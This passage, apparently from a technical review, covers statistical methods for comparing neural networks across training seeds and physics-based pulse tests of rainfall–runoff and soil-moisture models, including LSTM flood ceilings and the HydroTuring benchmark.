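Now average over many pairs of networks. The second term vanishes because u and v average zero, and the last one vanishes if the seeds are independent. The averages of u² and v² are the two variances, so

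mean of (a − b)² = (μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A² + σ_B²

and therefore

(μ_A − μ_B)² = mean of (a − b)² − σ_A² − σ_B²

Suppose recipes A and B have means of 2.0 and 2.4 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The mean squared difference between a network from A and one from B is then 0.41. Subtracting the two variances gives 0.41 − 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.16, and the square root of that is 0.4, the gap between the means. Seeds account for 0.25 of the 0.41, or about 61%.

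If the outputs are normally distributed across seeds, comparing one network from each recipe would put the recipes in the wrong order about 21% of the time. Averaging over five seeds per recipe reduces this to about 4%, but a standard test at the 5% level would still miss the difference more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 14 seeds per recipe.

With a limited number of seeds, the experimenter has to estimate each variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations from the average by the number of seeds minus one. Squaring the gap between the two averages overestimates the squared real difference, because the averages also contain seed noise. With five seeds each, the excess is 0.09/5 + 0.16/5 = 0.05 on average. Subtracting it can give a negative estimate, which means there is no evidence of a gap beyond what seeds would produce.

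Partial dependence curves also vary with the choice of examples that supply the baselines. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that the resulting variance at a grid point is the variance of the individual curves there divided by the number of examples. Adding examples therefore reduces this variance but not the variance between seeds.

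Using the same examples for every network reduces the sampling error in a comparison. In the running example with independent inputs, the partial dependences of f and g differ by 0.1875 at x1 = 0.5. If each network gets its own 100 random examples, the standard error of that difference is 0.059. If both get the same 100, it is 0.022, because much of the error cancels in the subtraction.

Means and variances can also be a poor summary. Suppose half of a recipe's seeds give a rising curve and half give a falling one. The average is flat, although no network has a flat curve. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) makes this point about explanations in general and advises checking that the models cluster around one explanation before treating their differences as variation around it. For sweeps, plotting every seed's curve is usually enough to check this.

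### A permutation test for whole curves

A sweep has many grid points, and testing each one separately produces false alarms. With 50 points and a 5% threshold, two identical recipes would appear to differ at 2.5 points on average. A permutation test avoids this by using one number for the whole curve:

1. Sweep every network from the same baseline over the same grid.
2. Average the curves within each recipe, subtract one average from the other, and record the largest absolute gap.
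3. Shuffle the recipe labels among the networks, keeping the group sizes the same, and calculate the largest gap again.
4. Repeat for every possible relabelling. The p-value is the share of relabellings, including the original one, with a gap at least as large as the original.

If both recipes produce the same functions with the same probabilities, the original labelling is no more likely than any other to give a large gap. The test needs no further training or network runs, because each relabelling only regroups existing curves. Any of the distances for comparing two sweeps can replace the largest gap.

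With five seeds per recipe, there are 10!/(5!·5!) = 252 relabellings. Swapping the two groups' labels leaves the absolute gap unchanged, so at least two relabellings, the original and its swap, always give the observed gap. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. With four seeds per recipe it is 2/70, or about 0.029. With three it is 2/20, or 0.1, so the test can't reach the 5% level even if the two groups of curves don't overlap.

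Ten seeds each allow 184,756 relabellings, so a random sample of them is more convenient. *Brain Networks Flow-Topology via Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) uses the usual formula for this case, where N is the number of sampled relabellings:

p = (1 + number of sampled gaps at least as large as the original) / (1 + N)

The added 1 counts the original labelling and prevents a p-value of zero. With 1,000 samples, the smallest possible value is 1/1,001.

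The largest gap often occurs where the seeds vary most, such as at the edge of the data, and a large, noisy gap there can hide a smaller, more consistent one elsewhere. Dividing the gap at each grid point by its standard error reduces this problem. An experimenter who sweeps 20 inputs should also take the largest value over all 20 curves, because testing each curve separately brings back the multiple-testing problem.

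A small p-value is evidence that the recipes produce different distributions of curves. The distributions may differ in spread as well as in average, so the experimenter should check both. A large p-value doesn't show that the recipes are equivalent, since there may have been too few seeds to detect a difference. To support equivalence, the experimenter has to choose a tolerance and show that the gap between the recipes is very likely smaller than that.

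### How much seeds change trained networks

Few published studies measure how much sweeps of neural networks vary between seeds. Apley's 50 networks had erratic partial dependence curves, but each network had its own training data, so the effect of the seed can't be separated from the effect of the data. Pizarroso and colleagues found that slope summaries barely varied across 50 networks of the same size, on a smooth problem with plenty of data. Recent work on other properties suggests that the effect of the seed can range from negligible to overwhelming.

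*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a verification program can prove that small changes to an input leave a network's label unchanged. Over ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNet-50 copies varied in accuracy by only about 0.1 points. These results come from different networks and tasks, but they suggest that networks with nearly the same accuracy can still differ in how sensitive they are to input changes.

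Slopes can be just as unstable when there is very little data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) uses the size of a network's slopes to select inputs from measurements of heat stress in 13 coral samples. When only the seed changed, the selected inputs overlapped about as much as random choices would, with a stability score between 0.00 and 0.06, where 1 means identical selections. A simple statistical test, which involves no seed, selected the same inputs every time. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, so this result is no reason to expect the same instability in a network trained on thousands of examples.

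*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a measure that hardly depends on the seed. The measure is the percentage of same-class image pairs that meet a geometric condition in a network trained on handwritten digits. In a fully connected network, this percentage had a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points across five seeds and 1.64 across three optimisers. The optimiser therefore seems to matter, but each was run only once, so this conclusion assumes that the seed has equally little effect with all three. Before training, the percentage ranged from 13% to nearly 100%, so training removed most of its dependence on the starting weights.

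*FlowGenesis* (2026) studies networks that change their own number of units during training. It compares differences within and between groups to test whether initial size affects what the networks learn. Networks that started at different sizes were not much less alike than networks that differed only in their seed. On a collection of news articles, networks with different initial sizes gave the same label to between 84.4% and 84.8% of the examples. Without the comparison between seeds, a reader could easily have attributed the disagreement on the remaining roughly 15% to initial size. The paper warns that the result does not establish statistical equivalence.

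The spread between seeds can depend on the architecture, so each recipe needs its own estimate. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares trained and untrained vision networks with recordings of brain activity. Its untrained ResNet and VGG networks varied more between seeds than its untrained vision transformer did.

A comparison can be imprecise even when the spread between seeds is small. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) tests how closely networks match human brain scans, using five seeds for each training method. In one higher visual area, the standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.002. But the choice of images added much more uncertainty, which left the comparison between training methods unresolved. The choice of baselines in a sweep is a similar source of uncertainty, which more seeds can't reduce.

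### Four models with the same score

The four models with identical scores from Biecek and colleagues show how far apart equally good models can be. They call these models the Rashomon quartet. All four learned from the same artificial data, with three inputs and 1,000 examples, and on separate test data they have an R² of 0.729, meaning that they explain 72.9% of the variance. Their root mean square error is 0.354. Their partial dependence curves, however, make different claims about the inputs:

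| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Rises in a straight line | Rises less than a third as steeply | Falls slightly |
| Decision tree | Rises, but flat at both ends | No effect | No effect |
| Random forest | Rises | Rises, half as strong as x1 | Rises, half as strong as x1 |
| Neural network | Rises | Rises, as strong as x1 | Changes direction |

The true relationship is y = sin((3·x1 + x2)/5) plus noise, so x1 matters about three times as much as x2, and x3 has no effect. The linear model gets the relative importance of the inputs nearly right but misses the curve. The neural network can fit a curve, but it gives too much weight to x2 and some to x3.

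The models can disagree so much because every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9. The tree can use x1 in place of x2. In the random forest, each tree considers a random selection of inputs, so x3 often stands in for x1. These substitutions reduce accuracy only slightly on real examples. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/3, so even the true function would have an error of about 0.333. With an error of 0.354, each model is typically only about 0.12 from the true function on the test data, and any two models are typically at most about 0.24 apart. Partial dependence also includes combinations that rarely occur in the data, such as a high x1 with a low x3, and the models can differ much more there.

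Biecek and colleagues drew confidence bands around the curves, and for most input values the bands don't overlap. This is good evidence that these four models differ, but not that neural networks in general treat x2 and x3 this way, because the researchers chose the network's seed and settings to make its score match the others. Training the same network with 20 new seeds would show whether the change of direction in x3 is typical.

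### Curves from all the near-best models

An alternative to choosing one model is to combine the curves of all the good ones. The Rashomon partial dependence profile of Cavus and colleagues is the average of the partial dependence curves in a Rashomon set. They ran H2O, a program that trains and tunes many kinds of models automatically, on 35 regression datasets for up to six minutes each. They kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best. To draw a band around the average, they repeatedly resampled the models and averaged again. Coverage is the share of the best model's curve that lies inside the band. The table shows five of the datasets, with errors and band widths in the units of each target:

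| Dataset | Near-best models | Best model's error | Mean band width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires | 21 of 22 | 112.5 | 5.9 | 14% |
| California housing | 6 of 13 | 45,532 | 8,782 | 27% |
| Abalone | 13 of 19 | 2.15 | 0.56 | 42% |
| Energy efficiency | 4 of 22 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Cars | 2 of 22 | 2,057 | 538 | 100% |

For forest fires, the best model predicts slightly less damage as temperature rises, while the average prediction of the near-best models clearly increases. Almost every model qualified as near-best, so the data give little reason to prefer the best model's curve.

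Coverage is hard to interpret because the band shows the uncertainty of the average curve, not the range of individual curves. The band narrows as the number of models grows, even if the models disagree just as much. With 21 models whose predictions are normally distributed at each input value, a typical model would be inside the band only about a third of the time. With two models, the band stretches from one curve to the other, so it contains the best model's curve almost by definition, and the datasets with two near-best models all have coverage of at least 96%. Cavus and colleagues found that coverage falls as the share of near-best models rises, with a correlation of −0.53. At least part of that correlation probably comes from the band narrowing as models are added. A band containing, say, the middle 90% of the individual curves would be a better measure of disagreement.

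A later extension, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), adds 29 classification datasets. Coverage was below 55% in 26 of them, but most had ten or more near-best models, so low values are unsurprising. The tests on artificial data are more informative because the true curves are known. The average curve was closer to the truth than the best model's curve in all 18 tests. In one very noisy test, averaging reduced the mean distance to the true curve from 0.232 to 0.150. Averaging helps because some of the models' errors cancel, which is also a reason to compare recipes by their average curves.

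In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) looked at rankings of inputs instead of curves. They simulated 81 datasets that differed in the number of inputs, their correlation, and the number of nonlinear terms and interactions. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. They ranked the inputs with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs. The gap between an input's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10% of the number of inputs but was sometimes much larger. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

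Wang and colleagues used simulated data, so they could check whether models that agree with each other also give correct explanations. The more the ten models agreed on their rankings, the closer the rankings were to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Agreement on predictions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the rankings, with a correlation of 0.09. The ten models could come from different families, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the model family.

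The software that produces near-best models also affects how much they disagree. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared H2O with a similar program, AutoGluon, on 28 classification datasets. AutoGluon produced larger sets of near-best models with more stable explanations. The models in H2O's smaller sets disagreed much more in their predictions and explanations.

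Woźnica and colleagues are concerned about "x-hacking", which means choosing a model because its explanation supports the desired story. The same can happen when comparing two recipes. Five seeds per recipe give 25 possible pairs of networks, and somebody could publish only the pair whose sweeps differ most. Showing the curves for all ten networks prevents this.

### What a stable difference says about architecture and data

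If the gap between two recipes is clearly larger than seeds can explain, the recipes lead to different functions on that training data, at least at the baselines and inputs tested. The architecture may not be the cause if the recipes also differ in other ways. For example, if one uses a recurrent network with a high learning rate and the other a transformer with a low one, either change could be responsible. Training both architectures at both learning rates would help separate the two effects. The length of training also needs to match, because checkpoints saved at different times during one run can fail different tests.

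Changing only the seed leaves the training data fixed, so a stable difference might still depend on peculiarities of that dataset. Varying both the seed and the data addresses this. The coral study trained networks with ten seeds on each of ten divisions of the data, so the two effects could be measured separately. In its main networks, the standard deviation of the score was 0.05 to 0.08 between seeds and 0.03 to 0.05 between divisions. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* trained each of 100 random forests on its own resampled data, so its bands combine both kinds of variation. Those bands are reasonable for judging how reliable a curve is, but they don't show how much of the variation comes from the seed and how much from the data.

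A stable difference between recipes with equal scores also suggests that the data underspecify the function, meaning that several different functions fit them about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that researchers have proved, in specific cases, that noisy data tend to allow many models of nearly equal accuracy. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, each additional interaction reduced the agreement between the models' predictions by about 17%, and each additional nonlinear term reduced it by about 12%. When several functions fit the data, the recipe determines which one the network learns, so a stable curve may reflect the recipe more than the real relationship between input and output.

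Fitting the linear model in the quartet involves no random choices, so its curves are identical every time, but they are straight only because a linear model can't produce any other shape. Agreement among 100 seeds of one neural network recipe can be misleading in the same way. Agreement between very different recipes is stronger evidence, though not proof.

More examples of the same kind may not settle which recipe is right. In the quartet, the most useful new examples would have high x3 and low x1 and x2. The true output is low there, while the random forest's predictions rise with x3. If nobody can collect such examples, the experimenter needs another way to know the correct response, such as a physical law.

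## Pulse tests of rainfall and soil-water models

A river model can lose 15% of its water and still match the measured flow closely, as the leaky model that Li and colleagues built for their HydroTuring benchmark shows. It sends the missing water to a sink that never appears in its outputs. The models predict runoff, the water that drains from a catchment into its river, and hydrologists commonly score such predictions with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

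NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measured flow from its mean)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. A watertight model scores 0.97 and the leaky one scores 0.93. Scores above 0.75 count as very good under a widely cited guideline, so the leaky model's score alone would give no reason to suspect a leak.

An experimenter can check a model's output by adding up the water. If 1,000 mm of rain falls and the model reports 550 mm of evaporation, 300 mm of runoff and no change in storage, 150 mm is missing. Physics also limits how a catchment can respond to a change. For example, if the air warms and rainfall stays the same, runoff must fall because more water evaporates. These checks make hydrology a good field for comparing networks with pulses, because the experimenter can often tell which of two responses is wrong without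 labelled examples.

### Paired runs in generated weather

HydroTuring turns such rules into 37 probes. Of these, 24 test the conservation of water, seven the conservation of energy and six the conservation of momentum. Eighteen compare two or more runs of the same case, usually as paired runs. Four of the rules are:

- A 120 mm storm added on one day must not lower runoff on any later day.
- A 60 mm storm must produce more runoff on a wet catchment than on a dry one.
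- If the largest storm grows up to tenfold, at least 10% of the added rain must run off.
- If snow falls as rain instead, the total runoff must stay the same to within 5% of the precipitation.

A model that ignores temperature can still balance its water budget and keep every store within its limits, so it can pass any test that uses a single run. Comparing that run with one in which the air is 3 degrees warmer exposes the defect, because the runoff doesn't change.

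A random generator produces the weather from a recorded number, here called a weather seed to distinguish it from the seed of a training run. There is no fixed test set for developers to train on, but anyone can recreate a failure from its weather seed. Each probe uses 3 to 12 weather seeds, and a model must pass with all of them. The model runs in a sealed software container that receives the weather and a description of the catchment but not the pass limits. Developers could still tune a model to the published rules, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so evaluators can add private probes.

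### Checking the probes on models known to be right or broken

A model can fail a probe because either the model or the probe is wrong. HydroTuring therefore includes 77 reference models, of which 18 obey the relevant law exactly and 59 have a deliberate defect. Before a probe enters the benchmark, it must pass the exact models chosen for it and fail each broken one on the criterion designed to catch its defect. The limit is too strict if an exact model fails, and the probe can't detect the defect if a broken model passes.

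One broken model calculates storage as whatever amount balances the water budget. The budget therefore always balances, but storage goes outside the physically possible range, which a separate criterion detects. Another broken model exaggerates each day's change in runoff, so its runoff drops too far after a storm and violates the rule that added rain must not lower later runoff.

The reference models also help to set the limits. The main water-budget probe allows up to 5% of the rain to be unaccounted for. Among the 22 evaluated models with a reported budget, the largest unaccounted share is 2.5%, while the leaky reference model loses 15%. Any limit between 2.6% and 15% would therefore give the same pass or fail results.

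A test can reveal a defect with one weather record and miss it with another. One broken model behaves correctly in ordinary storms but never releases more than 25 mm of runoff per day. In the extreme-rain probe, across ten weather seeds, the correct version released 56% to 100% of the added rain and the capped version released 1% to 22%. The capped version met the 10% minimum with four of the ten seeds. Testing with three seeds therefore exposes the cap for 116 of the 120 possible choices, and misses it only when all three seeds are among those four.

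The same check is useful before comparing two networks. The experimenter can cap the output of one copy of a network, leave another copy unchanged, and test whether the probe gives different responses for the two. If it doesn't, matching responses from the two networks being compared are no evidence that they handle extreme inputs alike.

### Results for 32 models

Li and colleagues tested three of the exact reference models, 22 process-based models (which calculate flows from hydrological equations), and seven models with neural networks or similar learned parts. Nearly half of the 1,184 combinations of model and probe have no verdict, mostly because the model doesn't output the quantities the probe requires. Among the 28 models with at least five verdicts, only the exact references passed every probe that applied to them.

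The learned models passed 74% of their probes and the process-based models passed 76%. These similar rates are weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally sound, because five of the seven learned models are snapshots of a single architecture and not all the models were tested with the same probes.

No evaluated model failed on the total water budget. Most failures were incorrect responses to changes, or stores and flows that went outside their physical limits. In one test, irrigation removes 380 mm of water over ten years, and 20 of the 27 models with a verdict showed no change in any part of their budget. Process-based models can therefore be wrong too, so a network that disagrees with one isn't necessarily wrong.

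### A flood-forecasting network

One of the learned models is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves its memory. Its weights are public and come from the line of models behind a global flood-forecasting study from 2024. It outputs only runoff and river discharge, so just 11 probes apply. It passed five and failed these six:

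| Change | Response of the LSTM | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm grows up to tenfold | 35 of 526 mm of added rain run off (7%) | At least 10% |
| 120 mm storm added | Later runoff falls 0.18 mm per day below the control | No fall |
| Air 3 degrees warmer | Runoff falls by 0.088 mm per mm of extra evaporative demand | At least 0.10 mm |
| Snow falls as rain | Runoff changes by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% |
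| No rain for two years | Runoff stays near 0.3 mm per day | Steady decline |
| Hourly instead of daily data | Runoff changes by 73.8% of the rain | At most 10% |

The extreme-rain failure is the most serious for flood forecasting. The soil in the simulated catchment can hold at most 320 mm of water, so it can't absorb the 526 mm of added rain, yet almost none of that rain appears in the river. In another probe, 32% of the rain from an added storm ran off, so the network's response seems to flatten as storms grow.

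The fall in runoff after the 120 mm storm is small compared with the storm but not compared with ordinary flow, since the same network settles at a runoff of 0.63 mm per day under constant rain of 2.5 mm per day.

Two of the failures are weaker evidence about the network's physics. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats each hourly rate as a daily amount, and its failure on hourly data mainly shows that it is unsuited to such data. With warmer air, its runoff changed in the right direction for all five weather seeds, but by too little for three. The response became stronger when Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's normally fixed climate description to match the weather, so part of its sensitivity to climate comes through that description.

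The five passes show that the network has learned some sensible behaviour. For example, its runoff never changes before an added storm arrives, and a wetter catchment releases 16.4 mm more from a 60 mm storm. HydroTuring publishes each measured value next to its verdict because an overall pass rate would combine these results with the failure on extreme rain.

### The ceiling on a network's floods

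An LSTM's output has an upper limit that anyone with the weights can calculate. For each memory cell, the network computes

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

where c_t is the content of the cell and g_t is the new information, which lies between −1 and 1. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t lie between 0 and 1 and control how much the cell keeps, takes in and passes on. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so h_t stays in that range too. With 64 cells, the predicted flow is

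flow = b + w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_64·h_64

and it can never exceed b + |w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_64|, however much rain falls.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for five LSTMs trained on data from 196 Swiss catchments and found that it averaged 73 mm per day. The training data contained 66 days with higher flows, including one of 183 mm, so the networks could not reproduce floods they had been trained on 20 times. Such days make up about 0.01% of the data and hardly affect the average error.

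To find out how the networks respond below the ceiling, Baste and colleagues selected 201 very wet days in 25 catchments. They replaced the actual rain with the amounts that engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They also gave the same storms to a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional hydrological model.

The LSTMs never predicted more than 60 mm of flow per day, even with 1,000 mm of rain per day for several days. For the event with the most runoff in each catchment, going from the 50-year to the 300-year storm raised the rain by 43% on average, the LSTMs' peak flow by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%. In the three events with the most runoff overall, the rain rose by 39% and the LSTMs' peak flow by only 6%, so the ratio of peak flow to rain fell by about 24%.

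Hydrologists expect this ratio to rise or at least stay the same in extreme storms, because more of the ground becomes saturated and can't absorb further rain. The hybrid's nearly proportional response is more plausible, but it follows from the model's built-in equations and isn't evidence that the network part models floods better.

The LSTMs did better on ordinary scores, with a median NSE of 0.84 compared with 0.79 for the hybrid. They also had the smaller error on the 201 wet days with the original rain, so even a test restricted to heavy rain would have led an engineer to choose the model that flattens out.

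The limits of tanh explain only part of the flattening. In one-day storms, many cells were still far from their limits, and increasing the rain barely changed how many reached them. Baste and colleagues found that the gates often kept the storm's input out of the memory or discarded what the memory already held. Even with its gates fully open, a cell that starts at zero can rise by at most 1 in a day, which gives a tanh of 0.76. It would have to reach about 1.47 to pass 0.9, the level the study counts as saturated. Three-day storms saturated more cells.

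Larger networks and more data help, but only partly. The table gives flows in mm per day:

| Network | Ceiling | Highest flow reached | Highest flow in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Giving more weight to the largest errors in training raised the ceiling of the 64-cell networks to about 101 mm per day. However, the highest flow they reached did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75.

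Jankowfsky, Kumar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Investigating the Upper Limit of ML-Based Stochastic Discharge Simulations*, they report that LSTMs in their earlier work at the risk-assessment company Moody's extrapolated well to rain from a weather generator if the training set was large enough. The two findings are compatible, because a network can extrapolate well to floods that stay far below its ceiling. Two LSTMs with the same score can have different ceilings, so it makes sense to calculate both ceilings before comparing the networks' responses to extreme rain.

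### Pulses of warmth without rain

Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, extracted an LSTM's responses to separate pulses of rain, temperature and potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited). The study covers 672 North American catchments where the LSTM predicts flow well. In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell.

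Warmth can add water to a river by melting snow, but it has no obvious way to do so in a catchment with little snow. Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal confounding. If rivers in a region usually rise in the warm season, a network can learn to use temperature as a substitute for the real cause. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often treated potential evaporation as a driver of snowmelt, probably because both increase in spring.

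The LSTM in HydroTuring, by contrast, reduced runoff when the air warmed. The two results are compatible because the networks differ and HydroTuring raises potential evaporation together with temperature. A network that wrongly increases runoff as temperature rises could still pass the test if the rise in potential evaporation reduces runoff by more. Pulsing the two inputs separately would reveal the error, although real weather rarely changes one without the other.

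Physical rules usually give only the direction of a response or a wide range for its size. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, gets a more detailed standard from measurements. Nobody can repeat a real storm with an extra pulse of rain, so he estimates impulse responses statistically from records of rain and flow. He does the same with an LSTM's output and compares the two. The estimated response can vary with rain intensity and ground wetness, as it should for a nonlinear system. However, the seasonal coincidences in historical records that can mislead a network can also distort these estimates.

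### Conserving water is not enough

If a network loses or invents water, an obvious remedy is to build conservation into its architecture. The mass-conserving perceptron does this by moving water between explicit stores. Li and colleagues tested five of its training checkpoints. All five balanced the long-term water budget to within 0.001% of the rain, but each failed other probes:

| Passes through the training data | Failed probes | Probes with a verdict |
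|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 27 | 2 | 20 |
| 619 | 4 | 21 |
| 2,707 | 6 | 20 |
| 2,999 | 6 | 20 |

The checkpoint after 2,707 passes conserves water but still responds badly to rain. Doubling a storm's rainfall increased simulated runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. This doesn't break the water budget, because the extra runoff can come out of storage or replace evaporation. The checkpoint also simulated 2.3 mm less runoff from a 60 mm storm when the catchment was wetter, although it should have simulated more.

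The best checkpoint came early, so longer training doesn't guarantee better physical behaviour. These counts can't show a general trend because they cover only one architecture, with 20 or 21 verdicts for each checkpoint. They do support Li and colleagues' suggestion that developers should use physical probes as well as scores to choose a checkpoint.

The dhbv2 model combines learned parameters with an explicit hydrological model. It passed the probes for extreme rain and warming that the LSTM failed, but failed six others. When snow fell as rain, its runoff changed by 34.8% of the rain, about four times the change in the LSTM's runoff. In the control run of another probe, it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain.

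### Wrong physics or unfamiliar inputs

A network that fails a HydroTuring probe may have learned wrong physics, or it may be working far outside the range of its training data. Li and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which. Most probes use one invented catchment of 250 square kilometres, with weather that matches no real river basin. The LSTM receives training averages for some catchment attributes and values calculated from the generated weather for others, so the combination may be unlike anything in its training data.

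The choice of these fixed values can determine the result. Each model needs an adapter, a small program that translates the benchmark's inputs into the ones the model expects. In an early evaluation of dhbv2, the adapter had to supply a seasonality attribute that the probe doesn't provide. One reasonable choice for this value changed the coefficient of variation of runoff, its standard deviation divided by its mean, from 1.1 to 0.07. This made the simulated runoff almost constant and changed two verdicts. A verdict therefore applies to a model together with its adapter. An experimenter comparing two networks should repeat the comparison with several plausible values for every attribute that the probe doesn't provide.

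Baste and colleagues face a similar problem because they changed the rain but not temperature or sunshine. They reduced the mismatch by adding extreme rain only on days that were already very wet. Their ceiling of 73 mm per day avoids the problem because it follows from the weights and holds for every possible input.

Another precaution is to choose the size of the pulse from the training data. For its forecasts in Miami-Dade, *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) takes the amounts of added rain from percentiles of the training period. Even so, in the study's experiments with a simulator, the actual rain plus the largest addition exceeded the training data's six-hour maximum of 149 mm in 25% of the test storms. The study labels results beyond the training data, which is better than deleting them because record floods are often what people most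 want to know about.

Li and colleagues plan to replace the invented catchment with real ones and keep the generated weather. This will rule out an unfamiliar catchment as the cause if a network still fails, but it won't rule out unfamiliar weather.

### The same storm over one cell and over a region

LandWM, the water-conserving model in *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, shows how much the width of a pulse can matter. It divides part of the southern Great Plains of the US into cells 9 km wide and simulates their soil water in six-hour steps. It learned from satellite measurements, without any soil moisture values. The researchers compared it with a version in which a GRU updates the soil water and does not have to conserve it.

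The two versions forecast almost equally well. The median correlation between their soil moisture and readings from 28 ground sensors was 0.82 for LandWM and 0.81 for the GRU, and 0.80 and 0.79 in ten-day forecasts. Removing all rain from the input made both much worse at predicting the satellite measurements, so both use the rain.

For the pulse test, the researchers added 30 mm of rain to a single cell in dry weather and compared its soil moisture with a run without the pulse. They then added the same rain to every cell. As a standard, they used the ground sensors' readings after isolated natural storms of 20 to 50 mm. Soil should absorb about the same amount whether or not it is also raining far away, so the same standard works for both widths. The table gives the median increase in soil moisture, the fraction of the soil's volume that is water:

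| Model | Rain on one cell | Rain on the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| LandWM, average of three seeds | 0.128 | not measured |
| LandWM, first seed | 0.117 | 0.035 |
| GRU, average of three seeds | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Ground sensors, natural storms | 0.108 | 0.108 |

These values describe the top 5 cm of soil, where an increase of 0.108 is 5.4 mm of water. With rain on one cell, LandWM adds 6.4 mm and the GRU only 0.1 mm. With rain everywhere, the GRU adds 5.6 mm, close to the sensor measurements, while LandWM adds less than 2 mm. Testing only one rainfall width would have made one model look right and the other badly wrong.

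Both errors arise because real storms are tens to hundreds of kilometres wide. The training data therefore contain practically no rain confined to a single cell, so the GRU could learn to ignore such rain. LandWM uses a block of three by three cells to calculate how much rain soaks in, so it could learn to send more to runoff when the neighbouring cells are also wet.

A variant of LandWM that uses data only from the cell itself supports this explanation. Its soil moisture rose by 0.055 with rain on one cell and by 0.053 with rain everywhere, so the dependence on width almost disappeared. But both values are only about half the rise the sensors measured, so removing the neighbours from the calculation doesn't give the model the right split between soil and runoff.

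LandWM's error matters more for forecasting, although the GRU's looks more dramatic, because wide storms are normal and a storm over a single 9 km cell is rare. The GRU's error matters more for predicting the effect of irrigating a single field. On days when a station recorded at least 10 mm of rain, soil moisture rose by a median of 0.051 at the sensors, 0.045 in the GRU's forecasts and 0.026 in LandWM's. The correlation scores didn't reveal LandWM's shortfall because they measure whether forecasts and observations rise and fall together, not the size of the changes.

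The 0.035 comes from a single training seed, so it should be compared with the 0.117 that the same seed gave for one cell. The mechanism explains this drop of more than two-thirds, but one seed isn't enough to measure how much the regional response varies between training runs. With one LandWM network and three GRU networks, a permutation test has only four relabellings and can't give a p-value below 0.25. The researchers could settle this without further training by running the regional pulse on the other two LandWM networks.

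In a simulated world, the researchers removed all rain and compared each model's response with the true response. Both had a correlation of 0.99 with the true response, but LandWM overestimated the size of the effect by 8% on average and the GRU by 31%. Because this experiment changed the rain everywhere at once, it could not show whether the GRU responds to rain on one cell. It also gave no sign that LandWM would respond too weakly to regional rain after training on real data.

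Tests at the two widths leave two possible explanations for the GRU's response to regional rain. The response could come from an interaction, in which a cell gets wetter only if rain falls both on it and on its neighbours, or rain on the neighbours could be enough by itself. Adding rain to every cell except the one under study would show which is true.

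## What the probes leave unexplored

Even a careful set of probes tests only a tiny part of the input space, so it can miss an important case, such as the regional rain that reversed the conclusion about LandWM and the GRU. Two networks can also produce the same outputs in different ways. A sweep can accurately show how a network responds even when that response doesn't match the real world. For images and text, it isn't obvious what counts as a single input.

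### The corners of the cube

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* bases its case against one-at-a-time changes on a geometric argument, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) repeat in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Suppose every input has a range of length 1, so the input space is a square for two inputs and a cube for three, and the baseline is at the centre. A sweep can go at most 1/2 from the centre before it reaches a face. All the sweeps therefore lie inside the ball of radius 1/2 that just fits in the cube. With more inputs, the corners move further away and the ball fills less of the cube:

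| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 2.24 |

Changing one input at a time from the centre of a cube of possible inputs stays within the ball inscribed in that cube. For an even number of inputs d, the ball fills a fraction (π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)! of the cube's volume. With ten inputs this is less than 0.25%, so Saltelli and colleagues conclude that one-at-a-time changes leave more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. They say even this overstates the coverage, because the changes explore only a "hypercross", the lines through the centre of the ball.

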